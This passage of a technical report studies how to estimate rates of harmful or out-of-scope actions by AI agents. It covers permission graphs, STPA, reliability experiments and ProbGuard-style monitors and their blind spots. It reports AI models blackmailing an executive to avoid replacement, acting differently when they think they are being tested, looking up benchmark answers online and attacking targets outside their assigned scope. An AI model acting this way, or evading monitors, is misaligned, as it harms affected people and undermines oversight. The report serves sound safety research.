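If the team removes the permission to publish, the step from B to C disappears. The graph has no other way into C, and the only way into D is through C, so both become unreachable. The agent can still download the library, repair its own copy and test it, but the repair never reaches anyone else. This is true whether the agent weighs up its options, picks at random or follows a stranger's instructions.

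On the other branch, removing the permission to edit the shared settings cuts the step from E to F, but G is still reachable. An agent that can send data anywhere on the internet could also post the company's source code on a public site, which leads straight from A to G. A modeller who drew the graph with the stand-in service in mind could easily leave that step out, since posting the code doesn't help the build pass. If she includes everything the internet permission allows, a model checker will find the one-step route, because an unconstrained chooser can take any available action, whether or not it helps with the task. To make G unreachable, the team has to restrict what the agent can send.

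### Starting from the losses

Analysts who use a model checker must decide for themselves which states are harmful. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it.

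The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses that the people concerned won't accept, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. List the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. State D is a hazard by this definition. Forty projects could run the altered library without trouble if none relied on the old date format, but the analyst assumes that some do. She doesn't estimate how many, or how likely the agent is to publish.

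In the third step, she considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the action "publish a library version", her row of the table might contain these entries:

| How the action could be unsafe | Entry for "publish a library version" |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | No hazard, since none of the agent's tasks requires it |
| The agent takes it | The agent publishes a changed version of a library that other teams use |
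| The agent takes it too early, too late or out of order | The agent publishes before the library's owners have tested the change |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The agent publishes one of two libraries that have to change together, and then its run ends |

The second entry is the case the modeller originally missed. She can find it without imagining why an agent would want to publish a library, because in STPA she asks the same four questions about every control action. She does have to list publishing as a control action, but she can get that from the credential's permissions.

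In the fourth step, the analyst returns to the reasons why the agent might take such an action. The agent might treat a working credential as permission to use it. It might also run only its own project's tests, so it gets no feedback from the other forty projects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to trace causal pathways to a loss of control and links them to specific characteristics of AI.

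### STPA on AI agents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tried STPA on a research agent inside an AI company and concluded that the method can find causes that less structured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applied it to a coding agent at an imaginary AI company built from real companies' public documents. The paper's control structure has three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent.

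The first of their eight hazards is that the AI system has more technical permissions than its task requires. By that definition, the build-repair agent has been in a hazardous state since the team gave it the credential, even if it never publishes anything. In one of their unsafe control actions, the safety staff shut down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. The decision may be right and the shutdown may work, but a slow approval procedure or a delayed alert makes it too late. According to the public documents that give a figure, people review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends.

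Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities because nobody has an established way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to take a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. They also rejected event trees, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They write that estimates made from public documents alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that the hazards they found occur in practice, and that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

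*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with a model checker. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs each of the tools it uses.

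The researchers used an adapted form of STPA to turn the losses that users and colleagues would care about into precise rules, such as a rule that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. They then described the tools and the data in a modelling language called Alloy, whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. Once the rules were added, it found none "with the given tools", and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. These results come from a small formal model, and the researchers had not yet built the software to apply the rules to a working agent. The check could also miss a leak that takes more steps than the set limit.

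STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so a team can't use it alone to work out which of the 320 is most likely. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that practitioners seldom look for hazards in machine-learning products in advance.

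Language models can do part of this analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one propose loss scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and treats the language model as one of the controllers. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

### Did operating systems solve this long ago?

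Operating systems have always had to handle users who might do anything. In May 2026, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues argued in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that AI agents present much the same problem. In their analogy, the language model is the user, its tools are the system calls that programs use to request services from the operating system, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel, the core that decides what to allow. They treat the language model as "a completely untrusted component". Other researchers had listed unpredictability among the reasons why agents are inherently insecure. Pirch and colleagues reply that the operating-system literature dealt with such problems in past decades, and that security researchers should use that knowledge before building new frameworks.

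They focus mainly on attackers and study extensible personal assistants. They exclude coding agents because they consider those more tightly controlled. But the argument also covers an agent that does harm unprompted, because a limit on every possible output applies regardless of what caused the output.

The analogy is weaker for actions a user is allowed to take. An operating system stops one user from reading another's files, but it lets users delete their own, even if they later regret it. The build-repair agent's credential permits publishing, so an access check would allow it to publish. Someone first has to decide that the agent shouldn't have that permission, and that decision can't be left to operating-system security. Pirch and colleagues also concede that some tasks people want agents to do remain insecure by design.

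Tran, Dhesi and colleagues are more doubtful about older methods in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (August 2026). They write that traditional security relies on static permissions and predictable interactions, while an agent's behaviour depends on context and is hard to anticipate. An agent may be permitted to read a sensitive record but still do wrong by passing it on, for example by including medical details from a health application in a message to a restaurant-booking service.

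A download-only credential stops any agent from publishing, however unpredictable its behaviour. Static permissions work less well when the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. If the library's owners had asked the agent to correct the date format, publishing the new version would have been its job. The permission graph has the same step from B to C in both cases, so removing that step also prevents the authorised publication. The modeller could include the team's request in each state, but someone would then have to judge whether "make the build pass" covers repairing a shared library.

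The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Tran and colleagues also want fixed limits on critical actions, whatever the agent decides, and add judgements about context for other actions. It remains unclear how much of an agent's useful work consists of these other actions, and neither paper measures it.

### Can security rest on prediction?

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (February 2026) argues that "security cannot rely on predicting agent behavior." An agent's output varies randomly and depends on whatever the agent has read, and he adds that nobody can inspect the reasoning that leads to an action.

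If security means a guarantee, he is right. A team that correctly predicts how rare a harmful publication is will probably still get one if it runs the agent often enough. But the team can't remove every permission, so it has to choose which ones to remove. The agent needs permission to edit the project's code, which also lets it switch off the failing tests. So any graph in which the agent can do its job has a reachable state where the build passes and the fault remains. Whether the team should accept that depends on how often the agent cheats, and worst-case analysis gives the same result for an agent that cheats in one run out of ten as for one that cheats in one out of a million.

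### When the map is wrong

A proof that a state is unreachable applies only to the map, and the real system may allow steps that the map leaves out. If the build server holds a forgotten administrator password that allows publishing, the real system has another step from B to C, and the agent can reach D after all. Any unknown flaw in the software can also add a step. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities within about six months of its release in November 2025, five of them critical. A map drawn at release would have left out the steps these vulnerabilities added. In several incidents in 2026, a boundary that people had relied on failed.

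The analysis still needs probabilities because the map may be wrong. Suppose that keeping company data off public servers depends on 50 access checks, and the team is 99% sure that each one works. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all 50 work is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The team can be much more confident in a bound that depends on one check, such as the registry rejecting new versions submitted with the agent's credential.

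The description of what counts as harm can be wrong too. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking what agents do, and warned that verification may use inaccurate formal models. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. That figure may not apply elsewhere, since Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims they graded the lowest rating for certainty. Still, a team that uses a language model to write its formal model should check the result by hand before trusting a proof based on it.

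Even an accurate map may not help much if the agent has broad access. Errico says companies routinely give agents more access than they need, and mentions a calendar tool with administrator rights over a whole workspace. Such an agent can reach almost every harmful state, so the analysis rules out very little. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent with three tools partly because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. Worst-case analysis therefore works best on narrow agents, which are also the least likely to behave unexpectedly. The build-repair agent still has a shell and internet access after losing its publishing permission, so the team needs to know which of the remaining harmful actions such agents actually take, and how often.

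## Controlled experiments: how much agents' actions vary between runs

The direct way to measure how often an agent takes an action is to give it the same task many times and count. Researchers have mostly done this to see how reliably agents finish their work, and less often to count harmful choices. The build-repair agent's team needs both kinds of result, because an agent's success rate doesn't show how often it exceeds its authority. An agent that always succeeds may do so by publishing a library without permission.

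### Five runs of every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times.

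To measure consistency of outcome, they take the fraction *p* of a task's runs that succeed, calculate

(2*p* − 1)²

and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, since the formula measures only whether the runs agree. Two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the score is twice that probability minus one. At 90%, two runs agree 82% of the time, and 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

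Five runs give only a coarse score. Four successes out of five score 0.36 and five score 1, with nothing in between. An agent whose true success rate is 50% should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree. The measured scores are therefore slightly too high. An early version of the formula made them too low by giving zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results. The team corrected the formula after four readers noticed the error.

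Two runs can reach the same outcome through different actions, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in the two runs. The other compares their order, by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the build-repair agent reads the log, edits the code and runs the tests in one run, and in the next reads the log, runs the tests and edits the code. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three actions, so the second score is 1/3.

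Princeton gives these scores for the 15 agents, where 1 is always best:

| What the score measures | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar use of time, money and computing | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
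| Accuracy kept when somebody rewords the task | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks with no rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. The team could therefore predict fairly well that its agent would read logs, edit files and run tests, but less well when it would do each. This matters for the missed cases, where the same actions are harmless in one order and harmful in another. For example, an agent might publish a library before running everyone's tests instead of after.

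The outcome scores are meaningful only alongside the success rates. The least accurate agent, which got 16.7% of its tasks right, scored 0.80 for consistency because it failed so regularly, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69. Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can vary more.

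Rewording a task was a bigger problem for many agents than broken tools. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, while keeping all the information. Most of the leading models coped well on the airline tasks, but several were much less accurate on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different web search.

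The experiment also partly shows how much runs vary without random sampling. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable output, but the runs still differed. One cause is rounding error, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Users can't set the temperature of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models' scores also vary because of ordinary sampling.

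### Whether the agent knows it has failed

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability", one of their four dimensions, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded, not whether an observer can predict what the agent will do. They ask for the confidence after the agent finishes the task, so it isn't strictly a forecast.

Calibration is the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence score than a failed one, and guessing would score 0.5. Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination hasn't improved much on GAIA, and in some recent models it got worse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its team can't use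 those scores to pick out the 30% of runs that failed.

Neither score would have flagged the repaired library. The build passed, so a confident agent would have been right.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured rule violations, which are closer to this report's subject. They had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for violations of listed rules. On the airline tasks, these included changing a booking without authorisation and skipping an identity check. GPT-4o also rated severity, which they converted to weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The mildness score is one minus the average weight among tasks with a violation. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of the violations were minor or moderate.

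They report safety separately and leave it out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes such harm in the other 1%. They also acknowledge that a language model's verdicts are not fully reliable. GPT-4o checked only the listed rules, so it could have missed harms they didn't cover.

### Eight successes in a row

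If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call this measure repeated-run success, or pass^k for *k* runs.

The 43% figure is based on the agent having the same 90% chance of success on every task. If the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average is still 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. This second agent is much easier to manage, because its team can learn which tasks not to give it.

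Real agents fail some tasks consistently and others only in some runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, using a set of everyday tasks called OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded three times in a row on 19% of them. It did so on 45.4%, which means that many of its failures were repeated failures on the same tasks. Results still varied a lot between runs. In ten attempts at each task, a similar agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

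The researchers then changed one suspected cause at a time. They first tried to remove randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and eliminating the rounding differences that depend on the server's other work. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still succeeded less often in all three runs than in a single run, so their runs still differed. Also giving the agent a fixed plan restored the third model's reliability to its level under ordinary sampling but didn't raise it further.

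They tested other causes on larger models. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded three times out of three:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
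| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

The researchers read the program that marks the task and stated its requirements in the instructions, which helped all three models. An agent told to "tidy the spreadsheet" might reasonably do any of several things, only one of which the program accepts. However, most of the improvement came from the agents succeeding more often, rather than more consistently. GPT-5's success rate in single runs rose by about 10 points, while the gap between that rate and its rate of succeeding three times in a row narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5. For Kimi the gap widened slightly.

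Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but initially made Claude perform worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this happened because Claude often solves problems with code, making changes that their method of summarising past runs couldn't capture.

The result about instructions is the most useful one for the build-repair agent. "Make the build pass" is about as vague as the original OSWorld tasks, and adding a sentence specifying whose code the agent may change would remove one source of variation. But the experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show how much such a sentence would reduce out-of-scope actions.

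### Systematic and random error

If the build-repair agent goes wrong in the same way in every run, its team can find the fault in testing and fix it. An agent that goes wrong differently each time is harder to correct. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is of each kind. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

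Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance is the scatter of the runs around that average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so 0 means that every error is systematic and 1 means that every error is random. It sampled Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times per question, on science and general-knowledge questions, real software repairs and questions about safety.

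The random share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues point out that these questions also tend to be harder, so they compared runs of the same question too. Runs longer than the median had a clearly higher random share than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of errors that were random fell with model size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger probably won't by itself eliminate random errors, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

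Two posts on the forum LessWrong dispute this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the paper's technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and objects that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the ordinary meaning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is right.

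The first objection is a good one, as a little arithmetic shows. In the software repairs, the researchers recorded which of a project's tests the agent's code passed. If the agent passes a given test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*. The systematic part is (1 − *p*)² and the random part is *p*(1 − *p*), so the random share is just *p*:

| Chance of passing the test | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
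|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The two agents vary equally between runs, but the one that is right nine times out of ten counts as nine times more "incoherent". This may partly explain the result on hard questions. If a small model always fails a question, its error is all systematic, while a larger model that sometimes succeeds has less systematic error and some random error. This doesn't explain the result for long and short runs, which were about equally accurate. But that result can't show that length causes random errors, because something going wrong may also make a run longer.

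An agent with a high random share can still be acting purposefully. If the build-repair agent publishes its corrected library in one run out of 200, the publication counts as random error, even though every step served the goal of a passing build. It fits neither of the categories that Hägele and colleagues contrast in their online summary, systematic pursuit of the wrong goal and "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal".

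The decomposition still helps in choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers to the same question reduces the random share. This works well when somebody can check the answer before using it, but helps a team much less if its agent has already published a library in one of the runs.

### Scenarios that tempt a model to do harm

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether 16 models from several companies would choose harmful actions when given control of the email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

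In a control version where the replacement shared the model's goals and nobody threatened to shut the model down, no model blackmailed anyone. For some models, either the threat or the conflict of goals alone could produce harmful behaviour. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Behaviour at these rates is very consistent. A model that blackmails in 96% of runs would score 0.85 on Rabanser and colleagues' formula, about as high as their best agents. An analyst who had seen ten runs could predict the eleventh with confidence. But she could hardly have predicted, before anybody tried it, that two changes to the story would take the rate from 96% to zero. The unpredictability is mostly between scenarios, and repeating one scenario doesn't reduce it.

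The scenario is also extreme. The researchers designed it to leave the model few options other than failure or harm, and Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. Coding agents rarely learn about an executive's affair, so analysts can't use the 96% in an event tree as the rate for a blocked agent. The result does suggest that finding no such behaviour in a different scenario would be weak evidence about this one.

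In *AURA-Eval* (unrelated to the AURA scoring method), Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) studied smaller changes in more ordinary situations. They started with 157 records of agents at work in which a risk arises without an attacker. They cut each record off just before an important decision, had 20 models supply the next thought and action, and had a panel of language models judge whether the action was safe. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action affects or whether anyone can undo it. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the computer is either running video-editing software or monitoring patients in intensive care.

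The largest reported effect came from whether the agent had a safe way to do what the user asked. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when they had one and 27% to 40% when they didn't. For general open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the rates were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%. These figures support the event tree's assumption that a blocked agent is more dangerous than an unblocked one. When they had no safe option, the leading models most often proposed an alternative, whereas open-weight models more often carried out the request anyway.

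Removing the chance for a person to review the action beforehand turned 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. A case can change from safe to unsafe even if the model behaves identically in both versions, because an action may be safe only when a confirmation screen will catch any mistake. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more reckless without review. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same situation. Either way, a team that removes an approval step shouldn't assume that its agent will become more careful to compensate.

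### A rate for an unrequested action

The UK AI Security Institute produced something much closer to the number a threat modeller wants. In September 2026 it reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had supplied before release, with the filters that block dangerous cyber activity switched off. The Next Web covered the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a full simulation, the agent completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, as a tampered shared library would.)

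This is a rate of out-of-scope action in almost exactly the sense used here, and it is far above the event tree's higher estimate of 1 in 100. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents were already doing security work as part of the Institute's test of cyber capabilities, and the publicly released version of Astra has its filters on.

The difference between the two models is also ambiguous, because the figures count completed attacks. The rate is the product of how often a model tries and how often it succeeds:

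P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(completed | attempted)

The results would have been much the same if Sol had attempted the attack as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often. A team needs to know which explanation is right, because an agent that rarely tries is fairly safe with broad access, while one that often tries and usually fails will become more dangerous when its skill next improves. In either case, a rate measured on Sol would have been a poor forecast for Astra.

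### Tests that the agent recognises

All of these rates were measured in situations the researchers chose. Rabanser and colleagues explain that traditional reliability engineering starts from a known mix of demands on a system, such as the number of times a year a valve has to close. Nobody knows this mix for agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no established way to average the rates from different scenarios into one rate for a company's own work. The build-repair team can get a closer estimate by staging runs with faults from its own logs, but those runs would still leave out faults it hasn't had yet.

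The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in its reasoning might explain part of the difference. Still, a gap that large could make a rate measured in tests nearly useless for predicting how the agent will act in real use.

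Suppose the build-repair agent oversteps in 10% of blocked runs that it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 80% of the team's rehearsals. The team will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

when the rate at work is 10%. More rehearsals would only make the team more certain of the wrong figure. The error would go the other way for an agent that takes more risks in rehearsals.

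Hints that give a test away can be easy to miss. Princeton's researchers found that the file locations they gave agents on GAIA contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts the questions and looked up the answers. The researchers discovered this through an audit of the software, since a correct answer copied from the website would have counted as a success. They have since removed the name from the file locations and blocked the common sites.

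## Statistical models fitted to recorded behaviour

A company that has already deployed agents has logs of thousands of real runs, which provide evidence that staged tests cannot. An analyst can fit a statistical model to these logs and use it to forecast later runs. This works well for frequent actions. But threat modellers mostly care about actions that are rare in the logs or missing from them, so they need to know how far they can trust the model beyond the runs it was fitted to.

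### The build-repair agent as a Markov chain

A simple model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the present state. The build-repair agent's logs might produce this one, with invented figures:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Done | 0.9 |
| Working | Blocked | 0.1 |
| Blocked | Working | 0.99 |
| Blocked | Out of scope | 0.01 |

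A run ends when it reaches "done" or "out of scope". Let *w* be the chance that a run now in the working state ends out of scope, and *b* the same chance for a run that is now blocked. A working agent has to be blocked before it can overstep, so

*w* = 0.1*b*

A blocked agent either oversteps at once or goes back to work and takes its chances again:

*b* = 0.01 + 0.99*w*

Putting the first equation into the second gives *b* = 0.01 + 0.099*b*, so *b* = 0.01/0.901, or about 1.1%, and *w* is about 0.11%. Unlike the event tree, the chain allows for an agent that something blocks several times in one run. It also updates during the run, since the risk rises tenfold when the agent gets stuck. (A worst-case analysis would put the risk for a blocked agent at 100%.)

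### How ProbGuard builds its chain

*ProbGuard* describes a monitor that learns a chain like this from recorded runs and consults it while the agent works. Its main example is a household robot that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then gets a second task, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. Neither action is dangerous alone, but the danger grows while the stove is unattended, so the rule bars the robot from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on.

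An analyst who knows the setting first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The answers at any moment make up a symbolic state. Three questions allow at most eight states, and the analyst removes any combination that can't occur. The model omits everything else, such as what is in the pot.

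The software then converts each recorded run into a sequence of states and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps and turned the stove on at 31 of them, so that transition gets a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%.

Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything that hasn't happened yet. To avoid this, the software adds one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle. If *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded steps from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ the number of steps out of *i* altogether, and *k*ᵢ the number of possible transitions out of *i*, then

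P(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Impossible transitions stay at zero. A car that has crashed, for example, can't go on to reach its destination.

This adjustment, called smoothing, has a large effect when there are few runs. Suppose the build-repair team records 30 runs of an agent that follows the chain above. The team would expect about three blocks, and 97% of the time it would see no out-of-scope action, so the risk estimated from the raw counts would be zero. With smoothing, if the agent returned to work after each of three blocks, the estimated chance of overstepping at each block would be one in five. The estimated risk for a whole run would be about 2.5%, more than 20 times the true figure, and most of that estimate would come from the ones that the software added to the counts.

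The researchers therefore use an earlier theorem to calculate how many runs are enough for the learned chance of staying safe to lie within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the driving tests the number is impractically large, because the car stays in the same symbolic state more than 99.9% of the time and small errors in the rare transitions have large effects. Dropping the smoothing reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs but weakens the guarantee.

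The experiments used 30 runs per scenario, which the researchers acknowledge is well below these figures, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reported results. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be too loose for the build-repair agent. An ε of 0.1 allows an error of ten percentage points, so a chain that met the standard could put the risk at 0.11% when it was really 10%. A smaller ε would require many more runs, because the formula contains 1/ε².

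Once the chain is ready, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe starting from each state. As the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability for its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt that includes the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence.

### Cars and kitchens

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system, in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model, so the tests show that the monitor works on a system acting in an uncertain environment, but not how well it suits an AI agent. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor always gave a warning beforehand. When it was set to warn if the chance of staying safe fell below 30%, the average warning came up to 15.84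 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario, and safe drives triggered no false alarms. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those it came only 0.01 seconds ahead.

The paper also reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but these came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%. At 0.5 it was still 75%.

In the household tests, the monitor watched a simulated robot that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model.

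| What the monitor did | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halted the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halted the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halted the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halted the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warned the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot then finished only about one task in ten. Safety gains have to be weighed against task completion, because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. The warnings achieved a better balance, cutting unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the original task completion. The most lenient halting rule allowed about as many finished tasks, but twice as much unsafe behaviour.

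A robot that behaves unsafely 40% of the time gives a monitor many unsafe actions to predict, but the build-repair agent still has a 98.9% chance of staying in scope when it is blocked. None of the thresholds in the table would therefore ever trigger an alarm. A threshold of 0.99 would trigger one at every block, producing about 1,100 alarms for about 11 out-of-scope actions over 10,000 runs a year. This would be fine if each alarm only added a reminder to the prompt, but it would take a lot of staff time if each alarm called a person.

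The monitor also changes the behaviour it predicts. The researchers collected their runs beforehand and didn't update the chain afterwards, so its counts may not describe what an agent does after being stopped. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

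### When the chain forgets

A Markov chain ignores how the agent reached its present state. Suppose the build-repair agent never oversteps at the first block in a run but has a 10% chance of overstepping at each later one. About a tenth of all blocks are repeats, so the analyst would find overstepping after about 1% of blocks and fit the same chain as before. The chain's overall figure of 0.11% would be right. But when the agent has just been blocked again, and the risk is highest, the chain gives a 1.1% chance of ending out of scope, while the true chance is about 11%.

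The analyst can fix this by adding a predicate for whether anything has blocked the agent earlier in the run. But she has to suspect the pattern first, and each extra predicate can double the number of states. Ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states, and each state needs enough visits for a decent estimate. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that too coarse a description can bias the risk estimate, and that its sample-size guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

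### Near misses as data

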